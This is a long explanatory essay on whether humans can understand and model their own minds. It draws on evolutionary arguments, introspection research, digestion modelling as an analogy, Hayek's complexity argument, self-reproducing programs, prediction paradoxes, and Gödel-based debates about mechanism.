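# Whether humans can understand their own minds well enough to model them, and whether evolution would have given them that understanding

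## What the question asks

Humans use their own minds to study their minds. Whether they can understand them well enough to model them is a question for epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and the philosophy of mind, though much of the evidence comes from psychology, evolutionary biology, neuroscience and mathematical logic. A model here is any representation from which someone can work out what a system does, such as a set of equations, a computer simulation or a physical replica.

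One line of reasoning gives a pessimistic answer on evolutionary grounds. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Natural selection rewards what a mind does, not insight into how the mind does it.
2. So humans lack understanding of their own cognition.
3. Modelling a system requires understanding it.
4. So humans cannot model human cognition.

The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner addressed the evolutionary part of the question in a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 52* (2024) reproduces. He observed that no sensory nerves run to important parts of the brain, which is why a surgeon can operate on it without anaesthesia. He argued that natural selection would not have favoured such nerves before people could talk, and that speech came very late in the history of the species. However, the absence of these nerves falls far short of showing that a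 science of the mind cannot succeed.

### Where the argument can fail

The claim that selection did not favour insight into our own minds may be false. If some such insight helped our ancestors cooperate, teach or outguess rivals, then selection did favour it. Evolutionary theory and comparisons of adults with children and other animals both bear on this.

Even if the claim is true, it does not follow that humans lack the understanding, because people know many things that never helped anyone survive. In *An Argument Against Materialism*, the philosopher Colin McGinn considers a similar inference, that perhaps introspection reveals nothing of the mind's material nature because such knowledge has no biological payoff. He dismisses it in a parenthesis, saying that we know lots of useless things, but he points to a real gap in the inference. "Lack" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody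 is born with the understanding or that nobody could ever acquire it. Facts about selection bear most directly on what people are born with or pick up without effort, while the conclusion needs the much stronger claim about what they could ever acquire. Psychologists can test how much insight people have without training by comparing what people report about their own thinking with what demonstrably influenced them.

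There are other reasons to doubt the premise that modelling requires understanding. An engineer can fit a curve to a machine's past behaviour, or copy the machine part by part, with little idea of why it works. The relevant evidence comes from studies of people using tools they do not understand and from the practice of large-scale science.

The conclusion that humans cannot understand their own minds well enough to model them might be true even if the evolutionary story were wrong. Certain theorems limit what a formal system or a computer can prove or predict about itself, and if they apply to minds at all, they apply however those minds arose. A sufficiently good model of human cognition would refute the conclusion, whatever selection rewarded.

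### Five meanings of "understanding"

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as understanding the mind well enough. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), twelve researchers gave answers ranging from "never" to "eventually", partly because they had different achievements in mind. At least five such achievements are worth distinguishing.

Everyone uses a mind without needing a theory of how it works. In *Thinking Without Thinking*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, compared this to walking, saying that people do not know how their muscles carry them along and know little more about whatever does their mental work.

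A person can also monitor a mind, that is, keep track of how well it is working. Psychologists call this metacognition. Someone who looks up a telephone number because they feel unsure of it has judged their own memory, perhaps quite accurately, while knowing nothing about how memory stores numbers.

We might be able to explain how minds work in general without being able to predict what a particular mind will do, just as biologists can explain how new species arise without being able to say which will arise next. The economist Friedrich Hayek called this "explanation of the principle" and thought it was the most that human brains could achieve in explaining themselves.

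Predicting a mind in detail requires more, because it means working out what a particular person will decide, or what a particular group of nerve cells will do a moment from now. Arjun Bharioke, one of the twelve researchers, would claim some understanding of a circuit if he could predict what a given neuron in it was about to do and then check the prediction. He says neuroscientists do not yet have even general rules for making such predictions.

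Last, someone might build a working copy. One way is emulation, which reproduces a system's behaviour by copying its parts and their connections, with or without a theory of the whole. Bharioke denies that owning a replica would amount to understanding. Ehud Ahissar, another of the twelve, quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that what he could not create, he did not understand, and adds that building a thing soon exposes theories that cannot work. The two positions are compatible, because Feynman's remark makes creation necessary for understanding, while Bharioke denies that it is enough.

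These distinctions reveal a logical weakness in the four-step argument, which is valid only if "understanding" means the same thing both times it is used. The claim that humans don't understand their own cognition is most plausible if understanding means seeing the machinery from the inside. The claim that modelling requires understanding is most plausible if it means having a decent general explanation, however one came by it. A reader who doesn't notice the change in meaning will find the argument far more convincing than it is.

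### From the inside and from the outside

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as learning about one's own current or very recent mental states or processes in a way that no one else can. This is the first-person route. The third-person route relies on observed behaviour, experiments and brain recordings, and is open to everyone, including the person whose mind it is. A man who discovers that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror has used the third-person route rather than introspection, since anyone else in the room could have learned it in the same way.

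The encyclopedia also distinguishes introspection from the constant, automatic checking that some brain systems may carry out on others. A person's brain could therefore monitor itself a great deal, while the person could report almost none of this monitoring by introspecting.

In describing what introspection can reach, philosophers and psychologists distinguish mental content from mental process. When asked for the capital of Peru, many people will find that "Lima" simply comes to mind. The thought of Lima is content, and whatever memory search produced it is process, about which most people could say nothing. The nineteenth-century psychologist Wilhelm Wundt had already made this distinction. *Over-rating Consciousness* opens with a passage in which he wrote of the mind's preparatory work that "only the results of it become conscious."

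According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no major contemporary philosopher believes that introspection can discover everything in the mind. The usual examples of what it misses are the early stages of vision and the picking out of speech sounds. The disagreement is over how much else it misses. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson held in 1977 that people have no special access to the processes behind their attitudes and behaviour, but they allowed that people can know the attitudes themselves, and their current sensations, with "near certainty". The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further in *How we know our own minds*. He accepts that people can introspect their perceptions and mental images, but argues that they learn of their own attitudes, such as beliefs, only by interpreting themselves, so quickly and unconsciously that the interpretation feels like direct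 observation.

An opaque mind has little or no direct access to its own processes. Even on Carruthers's view, such a mind knows many of its contents and may be a good judge of its own reliability. It could also still study its processes from the outside, because opacity only limits what it can learn by introspection.

### The case of digestion

Digestion shows how much people can learn through the third-person route alone. They feel hunger, fullness and the occasional cramp, but they cannot introspect on the release of bile, and evolution did not give them a theory of it. People can nevertheless model digestion, so the same four-step argument reaches a false conclusion when "digestion" replaces "cognition": selection rewarded digesting, not knowing how digestion works, so humans do not understand digestion, so they cannot model it.

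In 1822 an accidental musket shot wounded Alexis St. Martin, who worked for a fur company on Mackinac Island, and the wound healed with an opening into his stomach. Over the following decade the army physician William Beaumont experimented on digestion through the hole and learned much about how gastric juice works. Having the stomach in his own body gave St. Martin no advantage over Beaumont in finding out how it worked.

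Physiologists have since made much progress in modeling digestion. van Aken (2024), in *Computer modeling of digestive processes in the alimentary tract*, describes a program that follows a meal through the mouth, three regions of the stomach and a chain of intestinal compartments. Minute by minute, it calculates the amounts of starch, fat, acid, enzymes and other substances in each compartment, along with the hormones that slow or speed the emptying of the stomach. One test used an earlier experiment with bread and pasta meals of similar composition. Blood glucose rose about as much after both meals, though the experimenters had expected it to rise less after the denser pasta. Insulin did rise less after the pasta. The program reproduced this pattern when van Aken changed only one thing between the two meals, making the pasta particles break down slightly more slowly. However, it understates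 the difference in how fast the gut absorbed the glucose, and he warns that such a match does not prove what caused the pattern in people.

Other models are narrower but more detailed. In *Gastric Mixing and Acid Diffusion in a Human Stomach*, Liu, Harrison and colleagues (2025) represented the liquid in a stomach as about 400,000 particles and found that the spread of acid depended more on diffusion than on the stomach's churning. No one could have learned this by paying attention to their own stomach. Simulating five minutes took about ten days on 36 processor cores. Researchers also build laboratory devices that imitate the gut. According to *Progress and challenges in designing dynamic in vitro gastric models*, they have standardised the chemical recipes for these devices but still find it hard to mimic the forces that act on solid food.

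Imperfect models can still be very useful. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, which includes the stomach and gut, in place of animal trials, as Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. In early versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, which does not happen in people. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* dates the repair to the 2017 version. Balmus and colleagues also write that some modellers start from known physiology and build upwards, while others fit a function to the responses they observe in patients, without deriving it from the underlying biology. If the second method yields useful predictions, as it often does for drug doses, then at least one kind of modelling needs very little understanding.

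### What might make the mind different

Natural selection gave us no insight into digestion, yet we can model it. A lack of evolved insight into our minds therefore does not by itself show that we cannot model them. An argument for that conclusion also needs a premise about what makes minds special.

The brain's complexity is the obvious reason to doubt that humans can understand their own minds, and several of the twelve researchers cite it. Pieter Goltstein remarks that the brain looks equally complicated at every level, so studying a single cell is no simpler. But this complexity is a reason to expect slow and partial progress, and it would be one even if evolution had given us some insight into the brain.

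Another difference points the opposite way. Daniel Dennett's *Whose access?* quotes the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who wrote that it doesn't matter to a person whether their kidneys resemble their neighbour's, but it matters that their minds do, because people are "natural psychologists" who would otherwise be in trouble. If he is right, there was selection pressure on people's grasp of minds but not on their grasp of kidneys or stomachs, and we should expect some inborn understanding of the mind. That understanding may still be inaccurate, and people studying the mind have a handicap that people studying bile do not. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg (2016) observes that people treat introspection as the best authority on how the mind works, and sometimes the only one, because they think it gives them direct access.

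The mind is the only thing people study that is also the instrument they study it with, and this difference worries people most. Physiologists, for example, do not use their stomachs to model the stomach. A well-known saying expresses this worry as a paradox: if the brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it.

The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to George Edgin Pugh's 1977 book *The Biological Origin of Human Values*. The book uses it as the epigraph to a chapter called "Mysteries of the Mind", credits it to Pugh's father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dates it in a footnote to around 1938. O'Toole checked a printed copy and found nothing earlier, so the only evidence for the date is George's own account, and he was about twelve at the time. His father was a physicist who, according to the archival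 directory SNAC, taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and worked on ballistics and magnetism. Writers often confuse the father with another of his sons, the IBM engineer Emerson W. Pugh, who was eight or nine in 1938. Robert Smith does so in *Comments on AI Quotes*. Others credit the biologist Lyall Watson, whose name was attached to the line by 1980, and Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* lists other people credited with it.

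The saying is a weaker argument than its fame suggests. If *C* is the complexity of a brain and *U(C)* is the greatest complexity that a brain of that kind can understand, the saying means that *U(C)* is smaller than *C* for every possible brain, so adding complexity never closes the gap. That may be true, but the saying offers no grounds for it. A reader of the website AskPhilosophers raised a similar worry, comparing the mind to an old computer that cannot run software written for a newer one. In reply, Heck (2013) conceded that nobody can rule this out in advance, since cats will never grasp calculus and human minds may be similarly beyond human understanding. But a mind need not fail to understand something just because it is studying itself, and there are many ways to measure complexity. The choice of measure matters because a general explanation leaves out most of the detail and can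 be far simpler than the thing it explains.

The saying also assumes that a single brain must understand itself, even though it uses the word "we". Scientists divide the work, record their findings and use computers for the calculations, so the fair comparison is between one brain and thousands of brains with libraries and computers. Emily Murphy, the law professor among the twelve researchers the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre consulted, doubts that any single human brain could understand something so complex. She then asks how people might express their shared knowledge in a form that someone could comprehend. That question is harder than the saying allows for, and it already arises for the gut. Van Aken wrote his program alone, but he used measurements that many other people had made.

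## Whether a system can hold a complete model of itself

Pugh's saying gives no reason why a brain could never understand something as complex as itself. Friedrich Hayek had offered one twenty-five years before the saying appeared in print, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), where he tried to prove that no brain can fully explain its own operations. His proof does not rely on evolution, so if it works, it applies to any mind, regardless of what traits natural selection favored.

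### Hayek's argument

Hayek argued that people explain an event by forming a model of it in their brains. They sort the parts of the event into familiar classes and use what they know about each class to work out how the parts will act together. A mechanic who recognises one part as a spring and another as a gear can tell what the two will do in a machine she has never seen. If explaining is a kind of classifying, any limit on what a brain can classify also limits what it can explain.

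Hayek then argued that a classifier must be more complex than the things it classifies. Suppose each object is either red or not, round or not, and heavy or not. Describing one object takes three yes-or-no answers, but a device that responds differently to every possible kind of object needs 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, responses. For *n* features it needs 2ⁿ responses, which is more than a million for twenty features. Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and a classifier's complexity by the number of classes it can tell apart. By these measures, the classifier is always more complex. His simplest illustration is a machine that sorts objects by length, which must be able to respond to many lengths even though each object has only one.

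Friedrich Hayek concluded that a brain can fully explain only things less complex than itself. A detailed explanation of the human brain would take a more complex brain, which could not fully explain itself either. He also thought people could not explain the brain piece by piece, because each mental process gets its character from its relations to all the others. Explaining one completely in physical terms would require explaining them all.

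Lewis, in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, calls this Hayek's "computational" argument and traces its first version to a 1943 essay. Hayek was then opposing behaviourists and philosophers who wanted scientists to describe human action in purely physical terms, without referring to ideas or purposes. If physical descriptions cannot fully replace mental ones, social scientists must keep referring to what people believe and want. Hayek needed to show only that the replacement cannot be complete, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can model a mind.

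### The principle and the detail

Hayek thought that people could still explain the principle on which the brain works. He contrasted this with an explanation of the detail, which covers what happens in a particular case. The difference is one of degree, since adding detail to a model makes it fit one case more closely but cover fewer others. For example, someone who understands clockwork knows how a clock's hands come to turn at a constant speed, but can't say before the clock is built exactly how fast it will run or where its hands will be at a given moment.

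People who know the general principle behind something can often work out the details by measuring and calculating more, but sometimes they can't. Hayek observed that even if we know everything about how waves form and travel, we will probably never predict the shape of the wave at one spot on the ocean at one moment. He regarded such limits as practical ones that people may hope to push back, but he believed the limit on the brain explaining itself was absolute.

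He then conceded, in paragraphs 8.81 and 8.82 of the book, that the limit applies only when the human brain itself has to do the classifying. People who knew the principle on which the brain works might be able to build a machine that fully reproduced the brain's action and predicted what the brain would do. He compared this to building a calculating machine to solve a problem that nobody has solved. The designers know the rules the machine follows, but they don't know the answer until the machine produces it. Hayek therefore thought humans might be able to model human cognition, and his argument, even if correct, doesn't show that they can't.

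### What the counting leaves out

The argument is not entirely correct, because it compares two different quantities. A device needs eight possible responses to tell apart all the objects that three yes-or-no features allow, but three answers are enough to describe any one of them. Three on-off switches have eight settings, so they can record any such object. If we count the recorder's features as Hayek counted the object's, it also has three. Similarly, a ruler can measure hundreds of lengths but is simpler than most of the things people measure with it.

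Hayek's other example was a calculating machine whose display goes up to 999,999,999. He pointed out that the machine cannot display the number of different calculations it can perform. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to 999,999,999 and another 499,999,999 pairs that add up to 999,999,998, and these are only two of the possible totals. Across all totals, the number of pairs is 500,000,000 squared, which has eighteen digits and is too long for the display. But anyone can work out this number on paper by squaring 5 and writing sixteen zeros after the result. The display limits only what the machine can show at one time, which is a much narrower limit than the one Hayek wanted to show.

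Hayek's argument applies only to complete explanations, and only to a brain working without external memory, such as pencil notes. In practice people use coarse models, and a coarse model of a brain can easily fit inside a brain. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, speculates that conscious thought serves partly as a self-model that people use to predict their own responses. Such a model would leave out nearly everything that neurons do.

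No part of a machine can record everything the whole machine is doing at a given moment, unless the machine's components vary together in ways that allow a shorter summary. Suppose a machine has 100 on-off switches and uses 40 of them to keep a record of all 100. The 100 switches have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings and the 40 have only 2⁴⁰, so many states of the machine must share the same record. The same limit applies to brains, so nobody could hold a complete, up-to-the-moment picture of their own brain activity. But a description of how a machine works can be short even when the machine is enormous, and this limit does not prevent the machine from storing one.

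### The regress of self-models

Hayek also argues, in paragraph 8.97, that a complete account of how the mind pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of that second picture, and so on without end. This argument does not depend on counting, and writers on simulated universes still use it. According to *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022), a computer that simulated its own universe exactly would have to simulate itself, and the simulated computer would have to do the same, which would take infinite resources.

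A program that prints its own text seems to present the same difficulty. The obvious way to write one is to put the text inside the program, as in *Print "hello"*. This prints *hello*, which is shorter than the program because it lacks the instruction and the quotation marks. Adding the missing parts inside the quotation marks lengthens the program as much as the output, so the output remains too short however many times the programmer does this.

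The solution is to use a single piece of text in two ways. Consider this instruction:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "cheese"

The output is *cheese "cheese"*. Now replace the word *cheese* with the instruction's own wording:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write an exact copy of it. The text contains one quoted copy of its opening words, with no further copy inside that one. A computer following the instruction carries out the words before the quotation and copies the words inside it. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) describes the two sets of words as having an active and a passive role, and gives DNA, which can help to produce a copy of itself, as a common example.

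The logician Stephen Kleene published the general result, now called his second recursion theorem, in 1938. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) notes that his proof in essence constructs a self-reproducing program, though nobody had yet built a computer. According to the theorem, if a computer can carry out a transformation that turns any program into another, some program does the same thing before and after it. For example, one transformation turns any text *x* into the program "print *x*". The theorem guarantees a program *e* that does the same as "print *e*", so *e* prints itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the mathematician John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine in the same way, from the transformation that turns *x* into "build a machine from description *x*".

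*Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) explains that, in practice, programmers may write a program as if they already had its full text. They can therefore write one that counts its own letters, translates itself into another language, or simulates itself. When a self-simulating program runs, the simulated program starts its own simulation a little later, and so on, but only a finite number have begun at any moment. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2025) used Kleene's theorem to prove that we might be living in a simulation that we ourselves are running. His proof assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, roughly that computers can in principle compute whatever physical processes do.

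The regress therefore does not make a complete self-description impossible, but a program that keeps simulating itself needs more and more memory. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* also raises the more serious problem that a computer simulating its universe exactly would have to represent every particle in that universe, perhaps 10⁸² of them, in its own internal state.

### Whether a printout counts as understanding

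Many people object that a self-printing program understands nothing. It handles its own text exactly as it would any other text. If someone gave you a complete printout of your own neurons, you would know hardly more about your mind than before. Bharioke said much the same about owning a replica of a brain.

The objection is sound, but the regress argument still fails, because it was supposed to show that a complete self-description could not exist. Understanding requires analysis as well as a description, and Kleene's theorem allows a program to apply any analysis that a computer can perform to its own text. Such analysis has limits. By Rice's theorem, no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has some given property, such as eventually printing a certain word. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes this theorem as a generalisation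 of Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But these limits apply just as much when a program analyses another program's text, so they give no special reason for pessimism about self-study.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also propose a result of their own, that no agent can be perfectly self-aware, but they only sketch a proof. Even if the result holds, building a useful model requires far less than perfect self-awareness.

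Kleene's theorem shows that some programs contain their own text, but not that every program does, and nobody has reason to think that brains contain a readable description of their own wiring. People have to get that description by studying brains from the outside, as they did with the stomach.

### The contrary agent

Predicting oneself raises a difficulty that even a complete description cannot remove. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) illustrates it with a computer that must predict at noon how a man will vote in a referendum that evening. The computer prints "yes" or "no" on a slip of paper. The man reads it and votes the other way, because he always does the opposite of what anyone predicts. If *P* is the prediction and *A* is the action, the man's character ensures that *A* = not-*P*, but a correct prediction requires *P* = *A*. Together these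 give *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution.

The case does not depend on free will, because a simple program can behave the same way by outputting 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1. It does not depend on ignorance either. If the computer prints "yes" whenever it can find no consistent answer, everyone who knows this can work out that the man will vote no, but if the computer printed "no", he would vote yes. Faster calculation doesn't help, because the man has all afternoon to react to the slip.

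Rummens and Cuypers contrast this embedded predictor, which is part of the world it predicts, with an external observer who has no effect on that world. The external observer could foresee both the slip and the vote, so the paradox does not refute determinism, though Takács argues that it shows determinism to be self-contradictory. Real predictors are never wholly external, but they often come close enough. Astronomers can predict Jupiter's position because their calculations have no appreciable effect on its orbit, and someone who seals a forecast of the man's vote in an envelope may well be right.

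The philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out in 1965 that the agent doesn't need to be told the prediction if he can calculate it. The paradox therefore also applies to people who predict their own choices, because they always know the prediction and can't hide it from themselves in an envelope.

### Predicting one's own choices

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper tried to prove that no physical predictor can fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in his paper. In two of them, Popper argues in effect that a predictor cannot describe its own describing, or cannot hold enough information about itself. The third uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Popper imagined a computer that would later be asked an unanswerable mathematical question about its own information, and he argued that it could not predict whether it would be able to answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply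 that a better computer would print an error message in response to such a question, and could predict that it would. They add that Popper seems to have admitted that his arguments were not fully convincing.

In 1960 the neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that even if brains are completely deterministic, a free choice remains "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. He counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not the person heard it and believed it. By that standard, no prediction of a human action is either true or false. Rummens and Cuypers reject the standard as highly implausible. They also deny that freedom depends on unpredictability. A man who sees no reason not to help his neighbour mend a shed is no less free because someone predicted that he would help.

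MacKay also claimed that a prediction cannot take account of the effect of the person's learning it. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, replies that engineers refuted this long ago with the mathematics they use to control machines. To see how a prediction can allow for its own effect, suppose that a man who hears that he will spend *P* pounds on lunch always spends ten pounds plus half of *P*. If someone tells him "twenty pounds", he will spend ten plus ten, and the prediction will come true. Such solutions are common where responses are gradual, although Rummens and Cuypers regard them as exceptional. If the man's spending changes continuously with the figure he hears, and always stays between zero and some maximum, at least one figure will come true. The contrary voter has no such figure because he has only two options and always chooses the one that wasn't predicted.

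### Wolpert's limits on inference

Wolpert generalized the contrary-agent argument into a set of theorems that cover observation and memory as well as prediction. His "inference device" has a setup, such as the question and data entered into a computer, and a yes-or-no conclusion. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, there is a setup that guarantees a correct conclusion about whether the quantity has that value.

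He proved that for every device there is a yes-or-no question that it cannot infer. One such question is whether the device will answer "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong because it did not answer "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because it did. For the same reason, no device can infer itself. These limits would remain even if the device had more computing power or its programmers included the correct answer in the setup.

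The question can also be about ordinary physical facts. The laws of physics determine which states the universe could be in an hour after the computer shows "yes". The computer can then be asked whether the universe will be outside that set of states an hour after it answers. In a deterministic universe, this is equivalent to asking whether the computer will show something other than "yes", so it cannot be sure of answering correctly. Wolpert concludes that the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error.

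Another of his theorems concerns two devices that people can set up independently of each other. If each could infer the other, someone could set up the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first. The devices cannot both do this, so at least one cannot infer the other. Two people therefore could not both predict each other infallibly, though one might infallibly predict the other.

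These are limits on guaranteed correctness, so they do not rule out a person predicting her own choices correctly nine times in ten. Wolpert also proves that for any given quantity, some device could infer it, and one device may be able to answer a question that another cannot. He says the limits are often irrelevant in practice because people usually want to know about particular things rather than everything.

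### Why a system cannot always outrun itself

A prediction also has to be finished before the event. A computer that simulates itself step by step can't do this, because every simulated step takes at least one real step. It would need a shortcut to predict its own behavior in time.

No shortcut for predicting a program's output works for every program. Suppose someone wrote a predictor that took the text of any program that prints "yes" or "no" and correctly reported, before the program finished, which word it would print. By Kleene's theorem, someone could then write a program that ran the predictor on its own text and printed the opposite word, so the predictor would be wrong about that program. Brcic and Yampolskiy trace most of the limits on deduction that they survey to a similar combination of self-reference and negation.

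Many particular systems do allow shortcuts. If a program counts down from a billion and then prints "yes", anyone who reads it knows the result long before the computer finishes counting. A man who has drunk coffee every morning for ten years can predict tomorrow's cup without simulating his neurons.

People can also use a second system to predict the first. If engineers built a working copy of a contrary man's brain and ran it faster than the original with the same inputs, they could find out what he was about to do, as long as they did not tell him. None of the theorems rules out this kind of prediction or an explanation of how he works. A single sentence can explain the contrary agent, and a programmer could copy it in a minute, even though nobody can correctly tell it what it will do next.

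## Whether a machine can know which machine it is

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can contain its own full text, but a machine might still be unable to recognise that text as its own. Suppose someone gives a mathematician the text of a long program and tells her that it describes exactly how she does mathematics. Philosophers and logicians have argued for more than sixty years about whether she could ever prove this. Their arguments start from two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

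### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check whether any list of formulas is a proof. A computer can also print the system's theorems one after another, so Gödel's results about formal systems also hold for machines that prove theorems.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system of the usual kind is useless, because it proves every statement. *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth* (Charlesworth, 2016) gives the example of someone who asserts both that 91 is prime and that it isn't. The first assertion implies that either 91 or 4 is prime. The second rules out 91, so it follows that 4 is prime.

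In his first incompleteness theorem, Gödel showed how to write a sentence about whole numbers, G, for any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, so that G amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it would also prove that it had done so. That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

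The second theorem depends on the system being able to carry out the same reasoning. It can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which only an inconsistent system can do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument and Benacerraf's reconstruction

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's work shows minds are not machines. Any consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a sentence like G that it cannot prove, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can do.

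In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003, first published in 1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf replied that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the machine is consistent, G is true. The machine can prove this conditional too, so to outdo it, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent. Benacerraf then worked out which assumptions would produce a real contradiction.

His argument begins with everything that some person, say Anna, can prove, where "prove" applies only to truths. Anna's output consists of these truths and whatever follows from them by elementary logic. It contains only truths, so it is consistent. Anna can follow this reasoning, so she can prove that her output is consistent. She can also prove that any machine whose output is part of hers is consistent, because any part of a consistent collection is consistent.

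Now suppose that for some machine M, all three of these assumptions hold:

1. Anna can prove that M is adequate for arithmetic, meaning that it can prove certain basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.
2. Anna can prove that M's output is part of her own.
3. M can prove everything in Anna's output.

The second assumption lets Anna prove that M is consistent, and the first lets her restate this as a formula about numbers. She needs M's program to write the formula, so watching the output of a sealed box would not be enough. By the third assumption, M can prove the formula too. M can therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem means that M is inconsistent. M's output is part of Anna's, so hers is inconsistent as well, which is impossible because it contains only truths.

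So for every machine, at least one of the three assumptions is false. Lucas wanted to reject the third, which would mean that Anna can prove things that no machine can. Benacerraf answered that the first or second might be false instead. Anna may be a machine whose program is too complicated for her to discover. He wrote that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one." A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical description of a computer.

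The third assumption requires M to match Anna, but doesn't require her to know that it does. So the contradiction would arise even if she came across a copy of herself without recognising it, as long as she could read its program and prove the first two claims about it.

### Lucas's reply

In *Satan stultified*, a rejoinder first published in 1968, Lucas (2003) says that he meant his argument as a way to answer any mechanist, someone who holds that minds are machines, and never as a proof from fixed premises. The mechanist must first say which machine Lucas is. By calling that machine Lucas's equal, the mechanist implies that it is consistent, which is the premise Benacerraf found missing. Lucas can then declare the machine's G true.

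If the mechanist won't name a machine, Lucas considers the position too empty to be worth holding. He also accuses the mechanist of a kind of inconsistency for maintaining that Lucas is some machine even though Lucas can show, for each particular machine, that he isn't that one.

The charge of emptiness is unfair, because learning that one of ten people in a room is a thief tells us something even if we can never find out which one. The charge of inconsistency depends on Lucas being able to rule out every machine. To rule one out, he must establish that it is consistent, and he admits that no general method exists for doing this. The mechanist's assurance that a machine is consistent doesn't prove that it is. If a neuroscientist tells Lucas, based on brain scans, that he is machine M, he gains some evidence that M is consistent and that its G is true, but he still hasn't proved G. A machine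 given the same report could draw the same conclusion with the same confidence.

Lucas's argument also requires that he be consistent himself. He argues that people correct contradictions when they find them, and that a rational person has to assume her own consistency to think at all. But he grants that no formal proof of it is possible, and calls the belief an act of faith.

### A paradox about proof and knowledge

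In an appendix, Benacerraf raised a doubt about his own argument. One of its principles is that whatever Anna can prove is true, and this seems to lead to a contradiction even without the three assumptions about M. Consider the sentence "Anna cannot prove this sentence." If she could prove it, it would be true, and so she could not prove it. Therefore she cannot prove it, and the sentence is true. But Anna can follow this argument, which proves the sentence. Benacerraf hoped he could keep enough of his principles to support his conclusion, and he left the matter for another paper.

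The same problem arises for knowledge. Philosophers call knowledge factive, meaning that whatever a person knows is true. If Anna thinks the bakery is open but arrives to find it closed, she only believed that it was open. If we replace "prove" with "know" in the paradoxical sentence, factivity leads to a contradiction in the same way, provided that Anna comes to know whatever she correctly deduces from things she knows.

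In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz turns this into an objection to Lucas's argument. The paradox arises whether or not Anna is a machine, and whether or not she can tell which sentences she knows. He concludes that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent. They work well enough in most contexts, but he thinks no serious philosophical argument can rest on them. If he is right, this objection applies to Benacerraf's conclusion as much as to Lucas's.

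A reader of Schwarz's blog replied that the problem may be with the concept of truth rather than knowledge. Take the sentence "It is not the case that this sentence is true and the sky is blue." The sentence cannot be true while the sky is blue, because it denies that combination. But then what it states is correct, so it is true, and therefore the sky isn't blue. Nobody would conclude that our concept of the sky is faulty. Schwarz agreed that paradoxes about knowledge are less surprising because knowledge requires truth. He had also offered a version about belief, which does not require truth, but he conceded that this version had a gap.

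### Knowing one's code or one's truthfulness

Logicians can block the paradox by using a formal language in which no sentence can directly state of itself that someone doesn't know it. In the 1980s William Reinhardt used such a language to study what an idealised machine could know about itself. The machine knows arithmetic and whatever follows logically from what it knows. When it knows something, it also knows that it knows it, and everything it knows is true.

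Reinhardt proved that if such a machine also knows that it is truthful, it cannot know its own code, the program that generates its knowledge. To see why, suppose it knows both. It can then describe a search program, E. Given the number of a program P, E goes through everything the machine knows and stops if it finds the statement "P runs forever when given its own number".

Suppose E is given its own number as input. If E stopped, the machine would know that E runs forever on this input, and since everything the machine knows is true, E would run forever. So E cannot stop. The machine can follow this argument, because it knows how E works and knows that everything it knows is true. It therefore knows that E runs forever, so E will eventually find that statement and stop, which is a contradiction. This is the paradox of "I do not know this sentence" again, now built out of arithmetic using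 the machine's code.

The contradiction arises only if a machine knows both that it is truthful and which code it has, and a machine can know either one without the other. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which code. Similarly, a person can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Carlson's result weakens Lucas's charge of inconsistency, because such a machine correctly believes that it is a machine and never wrongly rules out its own code.

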